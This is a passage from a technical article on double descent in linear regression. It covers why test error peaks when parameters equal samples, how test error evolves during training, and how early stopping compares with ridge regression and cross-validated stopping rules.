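Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, isolated this effect with 1,000 weights, a true weight vector of length 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, which makes the SNR 100. In terms of n, the excess error when n < p is

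r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n)

The formula gives an error of 0.51 with 500 samples and 0.19 with 900. With 990 samples, the error is back up to 1.00, the same as for a student with no data. It doesn't fall below its level at 900 until there are about 1,053 samples. Nakkiran's simulations, averaged over 50 trials, agreed closely with the formula.

A single extra sample has two opposing effects. It reveals one more direction, which on average reduces the missing signal by r²/p, or 0.001 in this example. It also brings a new label to fit. Most of the new input lies in the span of the old ones, and only a perpendicular part with squared length of about p − n is available for fitting this label without disturbing the others. The move must correct for the noise in the new label and for the error that previously fitted noise causes on the new input. Together these add roughly

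σ²(1 + n/(p − n))/(p − n)

to the variance. At 900 samples this comes to 0.01 × (1 + 9)/100 = 0.001, exactly cancelling the gain. At 980 samples it is 0.025, or 25 times the gain.

The turning point is at n/p = 1 − 1/√SNR, which is the local minimum of the error curve, reached here by adding samples rather than parameters. If the SNR is below 1, even the first sample raises the expected error, which keeps rising until n reaches p.

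Nakkiran's formula describes averages, which leaves open whether the effect is visible in a single data set. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error around its limit and uses the resulting confidence intervals to confirm that a larger sample can do worse. The extra examples contain useful information, but training to convergence can make the error larger when they are included. With 990 samples, discarding 90 at random before training would reduce the student's expected excess error from 1.00 to 0.19.

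### Changing p also changes the task

In this model, adding a weight also adds an input and changes the teacher's rule, so the curve does not show the effect of model size alone. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, argues that a family of varying problems like this does not give a double descent curve, because such a curve should describe increasingly large models of one fixed problem. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, point out that the model cannot separate the effect of extra parameters from the effect of extra input dimensions.

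This is a good reason not to read the overparameterised branch as advice about model size. It does not affect Nakkiran's result, where the number of examples changes but the rule and the inputs do not, so the peak at n = p isn't an artefact of changing the task. Testing whether more parameters help, however, requires a rule that stays fixed while the student grows.

### A fixed rule that the student sees only in part

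Hastie and colleagues provide one in their misspecified model, where the teacher uses more inputs than the student can see. The label is

y = xᵀβ₀ + wᵀθ + ε

The student observes the p inputs in x but not those in w. Let r² now be the total signal strength, ‖β₀‖² + ‖θ‖², and let κ be the fraction of it that comes from the observed inputs. When all the inputs are independent, the student cannot distinguish wᵀθ from label noise. The earlier formulas therefore still apply, with a signal strength of r²κ and a noise variance of σ² + r²(1 − κ). The hidden signal also causes an error of r²(1 − κ) on every new example, whatever the student's weights. The excess error becomes:

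r²(1 − κ) + (σ² + r²(1 − κ)) γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + (σ² + r²(1 − κ))/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

The number of hidden inputs does not appear in the error formula and can even be infinite. Adding a parameter now reveals another input of the same rule, so κ rises with γ. This reduces both the hidden signal and the student's effective noise. A very small student no longer has an advantage, because at γ = 0 it has no inputs and its error is r².

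The result depends on how quickly the extra inputs reveal the rule. Hastie and colleagues study the case 1 − κ = (1 + γ)^(−a), where a larger a means that the first inputs carry more of the signal. Near γ = 0, raising γ by a small δ reveals ar²δ of signal but adds (r² + σ²)δ of variance. If a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, the first parameters add at least as much error as they remove, and no underparameterised student beats a prediction of zero. If the SNR also exceeds 1, some overparameterised student does beat it, so the lowest error occurs above γ = 1.

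This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Minimising the formulas numerically for r² = 5 and σ² = 1 gives:

| a | Lowest error, γ < 1 | Lowest error, γ > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 at γ = 0 | 4.62 at γ = 5.3 |
| 2 | 4.59 at γ = 0.2 | 4.09 at γ = 2.8 |
| 3 | 3.66 at γ = 0.3 | 3.76 at γ = 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.22 at γ = 0.4 | 3.52 at γ = 1.9 |

The best overparameterised student has a lower test error than the best underparameterised one when a is below about 2.9. For a = 2, the error shows full double descent. It falls from 5 to 4.59, rises without limit at γ = 1, falls again to a lower minimum of 4.09, and then climbs back towards 5 as γ grows further. The advantage is modest and appears only where neither student does well. At a = 1, the best student of any size reduces the error by less than a tenth compared with predicting zero.

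Belkin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a student that uses p inputs chosen at random from a finite set of D, so that its share of the signal grows in proportion to p. As long as p is below n, each added input raises the error, so the best student in this range uses no inputs and predicts zero. The best choice overall is to use all D inputs whenever the SNR is greater than D/(D − n − 1), which is the condition for the full student to beat a prediction of zero.

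One of their examples has 40 samples, 100 inputs, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. Using every input gives a test error of 0.67, compared with 1.04 for predicting zero. In "prescient" selection, the student instead adds the inputs with the largest true weights first. If the squared weights decline as 1/j², where j is an input's rank, their formula gives a minimum test error of 0.12, at 14 inputs. Overparameterisation is thus a good choice when there are many weak inputs and no way to rank them, but a small model does far better when they can be ranked.

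*Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, a 2026 paper, extends this analysis to noisy data with wave-shaped features in place of Gaussian ones. Bach instead keeps the problem fixed by giving the student random combinations of a fixed set of inputs. Below the critical point, the variance is again σ²γ/(1 − γ), where γ is now the number of combinations per sample. The bias can itself be U-shaped, but not when the inputs are isotropic. Hastie and colleagues likewise find that the error eventually rises with γ in their isotropic misspecified model whenever the SNR exceeds 1, and that it can keep falling if the inputs vary more in the directions that matter for the rule.

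## Why does the error diverge when parameters equal samples?

The variance of a fully trained student grows without limit as γ approaches 1 from either side. At γ = 1, exactly one set of weights fits the training data. Those weights are very sensitive to label noise because the training inputs barely vary in some directions.

A student with two weights is at the critical point when trained on the two inputs used earlier, (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2). Suppose noise raises both labels by 0.4. The student fits this by adding (0.2, 0.2) to its weights. If noise instead raises the first label and lowers the second by 0.4 each, the student must add (1, −1), a change five times as long. The two inputs are so similar that only a large change in the weights can push their predictions in opposite directions. This change produces an error of 2 on a test input of (1, −1) and no error on a test input of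 (1, 1).

### Directions that the sample barely covers

As the training set grows, more of each new input lies in the span of the earlier inputs. When p = n, the earlier inputs leave only one direction free for the last. With 100 Gaussian inputs and 100 weights, the squared length of each input averages 100, but the last input's component in the free direction is a single standard normal number, whose square averages only 1. About 8% of the time, the size of this component is below 0.1, and the weights must then move by more than ten times the error in the last label to fit that error without changing the other 99 predictions.

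In large samples, the Marchenko–Pastur density at γ = 1 is

f(s) = √((4 − s)/s) / (2π), for s between 0 and 4

Near zero, the eigenvalue density behaves as 1/(π√s), so the fraction of directions whose eigenvalue is below a small s is about 2√s/π. For example, in about 6% of directions, the sample variance is less than a hundredth of the true variance. The converged variance is proportional to the average of 1/s, which is infinite for this density.

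### What the peak requires

Small eigenvalues are not enough to produce a peak. Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Double Descent Demystified* (2023), write the error that fitted noise causes on a test input x as a sum over directions. In the notation used here it is

Σ (vᵀx)(uᵀε) / √(ns)

Here v is an eigenvector of XᵀX/n with a nonzero eigenvalue s, and u is the matching unit vector of n entries, one for each training label. A term is large only when the training inputs vary little along v, the label errors line up with u, and the test input has a sizeable component along v.

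The article tests this by removing each ingredient in turn while varying the number of samples, on synthetic data and on three real data sets (house prices in California, diabetes and life expectancy):

| Ingredient | How the experiment removes it |
|---|---|
| Small eigenvalues | Set every singular value of the training inputs below a cutoff to zero |
| Test inputs that vary along weak directions | Project the test inputs onto the directions in which the training inputs vary most |
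| Label errors | Fit a linear model to the whole data set and replace the labels with its predictions |

All four data sets had a peak at p = n, and each removal prevented it. A later web version of *Double Descent Demystified* reports only that the first two removals made the peak smaller or eliminated it, depending on the cutoff. It also reports that deliberately aligning the label errors with the weakest direction raised the test error by a factor of 10 to 1,000 without affecting the training error.

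In the isotropic model, test inputs vary along the weak directions too, because the true variance is 1 in every direction and only the sample variance is small. Removing the label noise eliminates the divergence, because with n noiseless examples and n weights, the only exact fit is the teacher's weight vector, so the excess error falls to zero.

However, the label errors need not be random. Signal from inputs the student doesn't use acts as noise, as in the misspecified model, and so does any nonlinear part of the rule. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* gives an example with no label noise, where the student uses only some of the waves that make up the signal and the limiting error is still infinite at p = n. A peak in test error on real data therefore doesn't prove that the labels are noisy.

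Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, propose unfinished training as another source of the peak. Their bound on the excess error contains the factor (1 − ηs)²ᵏ, where η is the step size, k the number of steps and s the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. This factor is largest near p = n. In simulations with 20 samples and up to 100 parameters, they observed a peak even without label noise. Label noise made the bound's peak higher.

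In the isotropic model with r² held fixed, the bias at any given time increases with γ, so unfinished training does not produce a peak. The bias increases because dropping a random training example spreads the eigenvalues further apart on average, and a wider spread raises the average of exp(−2ts), which is convex in s. Whether slow optimisation alone creates a peak must then depend on how the inputs and the teacher change as parameters are added. The bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues assumes inputs of fixed length, whereas here the squared length of an input grows in proportion to p.

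### The divergence takes time

Even at γ = 1, the excess error is finite at every finite training time, because the variance at time t comes mostly from directions with eigenvalues around 1/t. A fraction of order 1/√t of the directions have such eigenvalues, and each contributes variance of order t, so their total contribution is of order √t.

The density near zero also gives the exact coefficients, because at late times the leading terms come only from eigenvalues of order 1/t. The bias is approximately

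r² ∫ exp(−2ts) / (π√s) ds = r²/√(2πt) ≈ 0.40 r²/√t

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. For the variance, substituting u = ts gives

σ² ∫ (1 − exp(−ts))² / (πs√s) ds = (σ²√t/π) ∫ (1 − exp(−u))² / (u√u) du

Integrating by parts shows that the last integral equals 4√π(1 − 1/√2), or about 2.08. At late times, then,

excess error ≈ 0.40 r²/√t + 0.66 σ²√t

Training a hundred times as long therefore increases the fitted noise by a factor of ten. The training error meanwhile falls as 0.40σ²/√t.

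An exact formula is also available. Setting s = 2 − 2cos θ turns the density into (1 + cos θ)/π for θ between 0 and π. The average fraction of signal still missing, g(t), then becomes a standard integral:

g(t) = exp(−2t)[I₀(2t) + I₁(2t)]

I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which most numerical software includes. Substituting this into the earlier expressions for the bias and for the growth rate of the variance gives

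bias = r² exp(−4t)[I₀(4t) + I₁(4t)]

variance = σ²[G(2t) − G(4t)/2]

where G(z) = exp(−z)[(2z + 1)I₀(z) + 2zI₁(z)] − 1.

For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Time t | Bias | Variance | Excess error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 0.26 | 2.19 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.70 | 1.84 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.62 | 2.25 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 6.12 | 6.32 | 0.04 |
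| 1,000 | 0.06 | 20.41 | 20.47 | 0.01 |

By t = 3, training has removed well over half of the student's initial excess error. By about t = 63, the excess error is back to 5, no better than with all weights at zero. The late-time approximation is too high by about σ²/2 because the true density lies below 1/(π√s) away from zero and ends at s = 4. At t = 100, the approximation gives 6.8 instead of 6.3.

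The peak also narrows as it grows. Near the critical point, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about (1 − γ)²/4, so a student with γ slightly different from 1 behaves like one with γ = 1 until t is about 4/(1 − γ)². At time t, the peak therefore covers values of γ within roughly 2/√t of 1, or from 0.8 to 1.2 at t = 100. Advani and Saxe plotted test error against the ratio of samples to parameters at five training times between 5 and 1,000, and a clear spike emerged near the critical point. An experiment that stops early may show only a low, broad bump there, or no bump.

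### Finite samples

With a finite number of examples and continuously distributed inputs, the smallest eigenvalue, s_min, is almost always positive, so the error stops growing once t is well past 1/s_min. The density of eigenvalues near zero gives an estimate of this time. On average, about 2n√s/π eigenvalues lie below s. This number reaches one at s ≈ 2.5/n², so the error should keep growing for a time of order n².

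*Smooth analysis of the condition number and the least singular value* (2008) recounts a result by Edelman for Gaussian inputs. Let u be the smallest singular value of X multiplied by √n. For large n, u is below t with probability 1 − exp(−t − t²/2), which does not depend on n. Since s_min equals u²/n², its median is about 0.30/n². With 100 examples and 100 weights, the slowest direction typically has a time constant of about 34,000. In half of all data sets of this size, that direction alone eventually adds more than 337σ² to the error.

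The final error for a typical data set is therefore of order nσ², which agrees with the error growing as √t for a time of order n². *Halting Time is Predictable for Large Models* (Paquette, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2020) likewise finds that with noisy labels at γ = 1, the squared distance between the initial and final weights grows in proportion to the dimension.

The average over data sets is infinite, though, because a few data sets have extremely small eigenvalues. Fitting the error in one label adds σ²/L² to the variance, where L is again the length of the part of that example's input perpendicular to the other inputs. For Gaussian inputs with p ≥ n, L² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal numbers. Belkin and colleagues use the fact that the mean of 1/L² is then 1/(p − n − 1) if p ≥ n + 2 and infinite otherwise. This gives the denominator of the exact variance, and a similar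 argument gives n − p − 1 below the critical point. The expected error of the fully trained student is therefore infinite when p is n − 1, n or n + 1.

Just outside this range, the expected error is finite but well above the large-sample limit. With 100 examples and 98 weights, the exact expected variance is 98σ², twice the 49σ² that the limiting formula gives. With 102 weights, the exact value is 100σ² and the limiting formula gives 50σ².

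The average error at p = n can be infinite even when the inputs are not Gaussian. *Least singular value and condition number of a square random matrix* (2020) proves that, for a square matrix of any fixed size with independent rows from a common distribution, the probability of a smallest singular value below ε is at least of order ε. The average of the inverse square of the smallest singular value is then infinite, provided that the matrix is singular with probability zero. Coin-flip inputs are an exception because they allow only finitely many matrices of a given size, and the minimum-norm solution ignores directions with a zero eigenvalue, so the expected error is large but finite.

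These averages are infinite only if training continues forever. At any finite time, each direction adds a bounded amount to the variance, so the expected error is finite. At p = n, the expected error keeps growing with t, even though the error on each data set eventually levels off.

### How fast training converges

The speed of convergence depends on how many eigenvalues lie close to the smallest nonzero one, s₋. When γ ≠ 1, s₋ is positive and the eigenvalue density rises from zero as √(s − s₋). The bias then approaches its final value as exp(−2s₋t)/t^(3/2). The variance converges more slowly, as exp(−s₋t)/t^(3/2), because squaring 1 − exp(−ts) gives a term of −2exp(−ts). At γ = 1, s₋ = 0, so the exponential factors disappear and only the power laws derived above remain.

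Paquette and colleagues find the same contrast in the squared length of the gradient, which many training programs use to decide when to stop. Away from γ = 1, its average after k steps falls exponentially, with an extra factor of k^(−3/2). At γ = 1, it falls as k^(−5/2) without label noise and as k^(−3/2) with it. In 8,000 runs with 4,096 weights at the critical point, the gradient followed the predicted curve so closely that the spread between runs was invisible on their plot. The standard worst-case bound on the gradient varied greatly between the noisy runs, because it depends on the distance to the final weights. The gradient is predictable even when the final weights are not, because the gradient along each direction is the remaining distance multiplied by s. The weakest directions therefore add almost nothing to the gradient, so a small gradient is poor evidence that the weights have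 settled.

A separate calculation provides a check on the growth law. Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, study how the loss on a training example changes if that example is left out of training. Averaged over examples, this difference Δ approximates the gap between test and training loss. It obeys

dΔ/dt = −cΔ + q

where the contraction factor c measures how strongly the shared examples pull the two training runs together, and the perturbation factor q measures how strongly the one omitted example pushes them apart.

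For linear regression with γ < 1, c tends to 2(1 − γ)²/(2 − γ) and q tends to σ²γ(1 − γ), both of which are positive. The gap therefore tends to q/c = σ²γ(2 − γ)/(2(1 − γ)). Computing the gap directly from the converged errors gives the same expression. Their loss is half the squared error, so the gap is half the difference between the test error, σ²/(1 − γ), and the training error, σ²(1 − γ). At γ = 1/2, both calculations give 0.75σ².

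At γ = 1, Yang and Chaudhari find that c decays as 1/t and q as 1/√t, which makes the gap grow as √t. The coefficients agree too. In the large-size limit q equals γ times the training error, here 0.40σ²/√t, and half the excess error is about 0.33σ²√t. Substituting both into their equation gives c = 1/(√2 t), the decay rate they derive. Above the critical point, both factors decay exponentially and the gap stays bounded. (Their stated rates for γ > 1 use (1 − 1/√γ)² as the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, but for XᵀX/n the value is γ times as large. The decay is exponential either way.)

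As training continues at γ = 1, the change in the weights caused by omitting one example shifts towards directions with ever smaller eigenvalues, of order 1/t at time t. These directions, about which the data contain the least information, also produce the √t growth in variance.

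## When should training stop, and how does stopping compare with ridge regression?

Stopping early avoids most of the variance that builds up in weak directions, but it also leaves some signal there unrecovered. In ridge regression, the size of the penalty controls the same tradeoff. In the isotropic model, the best penalty gives a slightly lower error than the best stopping time. Early stopping can do better when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

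### The best time for one direction

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, let q = exp(−ts) be the fraction of the signal still missing at time t. The average squared error along this direction is

(r²/p) q² + (σ²/(ns)) (1 − q)²

It is smallest at q = 1/(1 + SNR·s/γ), which gradient flow reaches at

t = (1/s) log(1 + SNR·s/γ)

Ridge regression with penalty λ leaves a fraction q = λ/(s + λ) of the signal missing in a direction with eigenvalue s. Its error is the same function of q as for early stopping, so the best q is also the same. Solving for the penalty gives λ = γ/SNR, which does not depend on s, so one penalty is best for every direction. The best stopping time does depend on s, so any single time is too early for some directions and too late for others.

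In the earlier example with 100 samples and 50 weights, the best stopping time is 6.9 in the weak direction (s = 0.1) and 1.5 in the strong one (s = 2). At t = 6.9, the error in the weak direction reaches its minimum of 0.050, half its starting value. By then the strong direction is far past its best time, but its error has risen only from 0.0048 to 0.0050. Because overtraining adds so little error in strong directions, one well-chosen stopping time can come close to the test error of the best ridge penalty.

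No stopping time gives a lower average error than ridge regression with λ = γ/SNR. Ali and colleagues point out that this penalty gives the lowest average error of any method when the noise and the true weights are Gaussian. The average errors of ridge and gradient flow depend only on the means and variances of the noise and weights, so gradient flow cannot beat ridge with this penalty for other distributions either.

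### One time for all directions

Because log(1 + x) is less than x, the best stopping time for every direction is less than SNR/γ. After t = SNR/γ, the error rises in every direction that training can change. The best stopping time for the whole student is therefore finite, even if the labels contain very little noise. This holds for any set of training inputs, as long as the test inputs are isotropic.

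The best ridge error has a closed form, which Advani and Saxe give in their own notation:

best ridge excess error = (√(b² + 4r²σ²) − b)/2, where b = σ² + r²(1/γ − 1)

The best stopped error has no such formula, but minimising the test error integral numerically is easy. For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the excess errors are:

| γ | Best ridge | Best stopped | Best time | Converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 4.8 | 1.00 |
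| 1 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.1 | infinite |
| 2 | 3.11 | 3.13 | 1.4 | 3.50 |

At this SNR, Advani and Saxe report a gap of under 3 percent between early stopping and ridge regression, largest near γ = 1. They compare test errors, which include σ², and by that measure the gaps in the table are 1.6, 1.7 and 0.5 percent. For excess error alone, the gap at γ = 0.5 is about 4 percent.

The exact stopping time matters little. At γ = 0.5, stopping at t = 3 instead of 4.8 raises the test error by 3 percent. Early stopping also helps less as γ grows. At γ = 10, the converged excess error is 4.61, close to the best ridge error of 4.59, which fits the observation that some very large networks need no early stopping.

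With the best penalty, the peak at γ = 1 disappears. As γ rises, b falls and the best ridge error rises steadily, so more samples always help. In Nakkiran's example, going from 900 to 990 samples raises the converged error but lowers the best ridge error from 0.15 to 0.10. The best stopped error at 990 samples is also about 0.10.

Stopping early helps even when the labels are mostly noise. At an SNR of 0.5 and γ = 2, training to convergence gives an excess error of 2.5r², compared with r² for always predicting zero. The best ridge penalty reduces the excess error to 0.85r².

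### How the best time grows with the signal-to-noise ratio

The best stopping time is later when the labels are less noisy. Advani and Saxe treat all the eigenvalues as equal and argue that this time grows roughly as the logarithm of the SNR. They note that the approximation is least accurate at γ = 1. There, the best stopping time grows linearly with the SNR.

Away from γ = 1, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, s₋, controls the late stages of training. The bias then falls at a rate proportional to SNR·s₋exp(−2s₋t)/(2t)^(3/2), and the variance grows at a rate proportional to γexp(−s₋t)/t^(3/2). Setting these equal gives, at high SNR,

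t ≈ (1/s₋) log(SNR·s₋/(2√2 γ))

At γ = 1, s₋ is zero and this formula breaks down. The late-time excess error from the previous section, 0.40r²/√t + 0.66σ²√t, applies instead. It is smallest at

t ≈ ((1 + √2)/4) SNR ≈ 0.60 SNR

where the excess error is about 1.03rσ. The best ridge error at high SNR is rσ, so stopping costs about 3 percent more. The linear rule is accurate even at an SNR of 5, where it gives t = 3.0 and the exact best time is 3.1.

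At high SNR, making the SNR ten times as large adds about 27 units of time to the best stopping time at γ = 0.5 and 13 at γ = 2, but multiplies it by ten at γ = 1. When γ is close to 1, the best stopping time also grows roughly linearly at first. At γ = 0.9, it does so until the SNR reaches a few hundred. At very low SNR, the best stopping time is close to SNR/γ for every γ.

### Bounds for any training inputs

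The comparison with ridge does not depend on the Marchenko–Pastur law. Ali and colleagues prove that if λ = 1/t, the error of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every time t. The proof uses two inequalities for x ≥ 0:

exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x)

1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985 x/(1 + x)

With x = ts, the left-hand sides are the fractions of signal that gradient flow misses and recovers, and 1/(1 + x) and x/(1 + x) are the same fractions for ridge. Squaring the first inequality shows that gradient flow has no more bias than ridge in any direction. Squaring the second shows that it has at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times ridge's variance. Summing over directions gives the bound.

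A second theorem compares the two methods when each has its best setting, and puts the ratio of their errors between 1 and 1.22. Its proof stops gradient flow at t = SNR/γ, the reciprocal of the best penalty. In a direction with eigenvalue s, the ratio of the two errors is then

(1 + x)[exp(−2x) + (1 − exp(−x))²/x], with x = SNR·s/γ

This expression peaks at about 1.2147, near x = 3.2. With isotropic inputs, t = SNR/γ is always later than the best stopping time, so the bound overstates the real gap.

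The theorems cover three kinds of error, but not all for the same true weights:

| Squared error in | Within 1.69 times ridge, λ = 1/t | Within 1.22 times ridge, both tuned |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | For every true weight vector | On average over random true weights |
| Predictions on the training inputs | For every true weight vector | On average over random true weights |
| Predictions on new inputs | On average over random true weights | On average over random true weights |

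The averages assume a spherical prior, meaning that the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction. For isotropic inputs, the first and third rows measure the same error, so the 1.69 bound covers new predictions for every true weight vector. Ali and colleagues left open whether it also does so for other inputs.

Actual ratios are much smaller. In Ali and colleagues' test case of 500 samples and 1,000 weights, the largest ratio along the path was 1.22, and the ratio between the two minimum errors was 1.004. When they matched the methods by the length of their weight vectors instead of by λ = 1/t, the largest ratio along the path was 1.005. They had no theory to explain this closer agreement.

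A weaker link exists beyond squared loss. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, consider any smooth convex loss f and T small steps of size η from zero. With λ = 1/(ηT), they show that the final weights θ satisfy

min over z of [f(z) + (λ/4)‖z‖²] ≤ f(θ) + (λ/4)‖θ‖² ≤ min over z of [f(z) + λ‖z‖²]

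The penalised training loss of the stopped weights therefore lies between its minimum values under two ridge penalties that differ by a factor of four. The result applies to logistic regression, for example, but it concerns only the training objective, so bounding the test error requires a further argument.

### Using a penalty instead of stopping

Gradient descent can also minimise the penalised objective. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, analyse this combination with a spherical prior on the true weights. They prove that no stopping time makes unpenalised gradient descent exactly match the best ridge error, except in trivial cases such as when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. With a penalty of at least γ/SNR and small enough steps, the test error falls at every step and approaches the ridge error for that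 penalty.

The one-direction formula explains why the error no longer rises. With a penalty λ, training recovers a growing fraction of the signal in each direction, up to a limit of s/(s + λ). The error is lowest when this fraction is s/(s + γ/SNR). If λ is at least γ/SNR, the limit does not exceed the best fraction, so training cannot overshoot it. A penalty above γ/SNR still prevents overtraining, but training then recovers too little of the signal.

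Ridge regression replaces the choice of a stopping time with the choice of a penalty. Early stopping still has a practical advantage, because a single run of gradient descent passes through every stopping time, whereas each new penalty needs another fit. Each step also takes only about np operations, so a run of fewer than min(n, p) steps takes less computation than solving one ridge problem directly.

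### When gradient descent beats ridge regression

The advantage of ridge depends on the spherical prior. Ali and colleagues show that gradient flow stopped at time t is itself the best possible method for a different Gaussian prior, in which the true weight along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s has variance

(σ²/n)(exp(ts) − 1)/s

This variance grows with s, so gradient flow suits a rule whose signal lies mainly in the directions where the inputs vary most.

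This is because ridge shrinks strong directions even when fitting them fully would add little noise. With λ = 0.1, ridge leaves about 5 percent of the signal missing in a direction with s = 2, while gradient flow at t = 10 leaves about two parts in a billion. If most of the signal is in such directions, ridge needs a smaller penalty to recover it, which lets in more noise from the weak directions.

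In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) show that, for inputs with any covariance and an SNR below a fixed limit, suitably stopped gradient descent has an excess error at most a constant times that of ridge. This largely settles the case that Ali and colleagues left open, since the prior no longer has to be spherical, but the constant can exceed 1.69. The formal theorem still averages over true weights whose components are uncorrelated, as they are if each has a random sign.

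Ridge regression's error, however, can exceed gradient descent's by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose the i-th largest variance of the inputs falls as i^(−a), and let k measure how strongly the true rule is weighted toward the high-variance directions. Wu and colleagues find that with n samples, the excess error of gradient descent shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2ak/(1+2ak)), the best possible worst-case rate, for every k ≥ 0. For k above 1, there are problems where ridge cannot improve on n^(−2a/(1+2a)), even with optimal tuning. With a = k = 2, the exponents are −0.89 and −0.80, so the ratio of ridge's error to gradient descent's grows without limit on these problems as n increases.

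This is consistent with ridge being optimal under a spherical prior, because problems whose true weights lie mostly along high-variance directions are not typical draws from that prior. With isotropic Gaussian inputs, the high-variance directions of the sample are random, so no true weight vector can align with them except by chance, and ridge with the best penalty keeps its small advantage over early stopping.

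Wu and colleagues also compare gradient descent with one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for a single step. Depending on the problem, either method can have the smaller error, by a factor that grows as a power of n. One pass can be too short to learn a signal that lies in weak directions. With a = 2 and k = 0.1, the worst-case error of one-pass stochastic gradient descent shrinks as about n^(−0.2), compared with n^(−0.29) for gradient descent.

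In their example of the opposite case, one input direction has variance n^(−0.9) and carries all the signal, while at least n² other directions share a total variance of about 1. The excess error of gradient descent is at least of order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time, even without label noise, while one pass of stochastic gradient descent has excess error of order log(n)/n.

The many weak directions cause this difference. They give each example a component almost perpendicular to all the others, and gradient descent can use it to fit that example's label without improving predictions on new inputs. Together, the weak directions act like a ridge penalty of about 1/n on the informative direction, so even unlimited training misses a fraction of about n^(−0.1) of the signal. A single pass never returns to an example, so memorising its label does not reduce the errors that drive later steps.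 Wu and colleagues show that gradient descent is never worse by more than a constant when the variances fall quickly, without such a long flat tail, as they do under an exact power law with a > 1.

### Choosing the stopping time from data

The formulas for the best stopping time require r² and σ², which are usually unknown. The common solution is to hold out some examples and stop when the error on them is lowest. This works less well when n and p are similar, because removing examples changes γ. Holding out a fifth of the data raises γ from 0.5 to 0.625, which for r² = 5 and σ² = 1 raises the best ridge excess error from 0.74 to 1.00. The held-out error is an accurate estimate for training on the smaller set, but it overestimates the error achievable with all the data.

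Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids most of this bias. It omits one example, trains on the rest, measures the squared error on the omitted example, and averages over all n choices. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that as n and p grow together, this estimate converges to the true test error at all steps simultaneously. In the limit, stopping where the estimate is lowest therefore gives the same test error as stopping at the best time. The proof does not require the true rule to be linear, but it does assume that the total training time stays bounded as the data set grows.

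Generalised cross-validation is an approximation that needs only one training run. It divides the training error by (1 − d/n)², where d is the effective number of fitted parameters, the sum of 1 − exp(−ts) over all directions. It gives the correct error for ridge regression in large samples, but Patil and colleagues show that for gradient descent it is wrong at almost every training time, even with isotropic Gaussian inputs and a linear rule. When γ exceeds 1, the estimate grows without limit as training continues, although the true error levels off.

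The estimate can be substantially wrong at γ = 1 too. For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the large-sample formulas give an estimate of 3.16 at t = 3, where the true test error is 2.84. At t = 100, the estimate is 12.7 and the true test error is 7.3. The estimate is lowest at about t = 1.6, roughly half the best stopping time, and stopping there gives a test error 4 percent above the minimum.

Patil and colleagues trace the failure to a shortcut that works for ridge but not for gradient descent. Suppose we omit an example, fit a ridge model to the rest, and then put the example back with the model's prediction as its label. The model already fits this label exactly, so refitting changes nothing. The leave-one-out error is therefore the ordinary training error divided by a known factor. In gradient descent, the model's predictions at earlier steps differ from its final prediction, so adding the example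 with the final prediction as its label alters the path. Updating the label at every step restores the result. For k steps with p close to n, this reduces the computation from about n³k operations to n³ + n²k + nk², which is still a lot for large data sets.

If the noise variance is known, another option is the discrepancy principle, which stops training when the training error falls to the noise level. In *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026) prove that this rule achieves the best possible worst-case error rate for stochastic gradient descent that repeatedly samples from a fixed data set. Their conditions include a sufficiently small step size and eigenvalues that fall faster than 1/j with their rank j. The threshold must be somewhat above the noise level, because the random choice of examples keeps the training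 error from settling.

A stopping rule with an optimal rate can still give a poor stopping time in a particular problem. In the isotropic model with γ = 0.5, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the training error reaches the noise variance at about t = 1.3. The test error is then 2.26, compared with its minimum of 1.77 at t = 4.8. By then the training error has fallen to 0.55, because a student with half as many weights as examples inevitably fits much of the noise while it learns the signal.

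Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, compute a stopping time without training the model or holding out data. They bound the average absolute test error above by the average absolute training error plus 2C‖β‖/√n, where C² is at least the mean squared length of an input. Training reduces the first term and increases the second, and they estimate when the sum stops falling. They recommend this method for students with no more weights than samples.

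In the isotropic Gaussian model, the bound is too loose for much of that range. Comparing the slopes of its two terms at t = 0 shows that the bound initially falls only if γ is below about 0.19·SNR/(1 + SNR). At an SNR of 5, that means more than six examples per weight. With fewer examples, the bound is lowest before training begins, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails in this case.

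One can instead estimate the signal and noise directly. Stark and Steinberger extend a method by Dicker (2014) that uses two averages from the training data. For isotropic inputs, ‖y‖²/n has expected value r² + σ², and ‖Xᵀy‖²/n² has expected value of about r²(1 + γ) + σ²γ. Solving for the unknowns gives the estimates

r² ≈ ‖Xᵀy‖²/n² − γ‖y‖²/n

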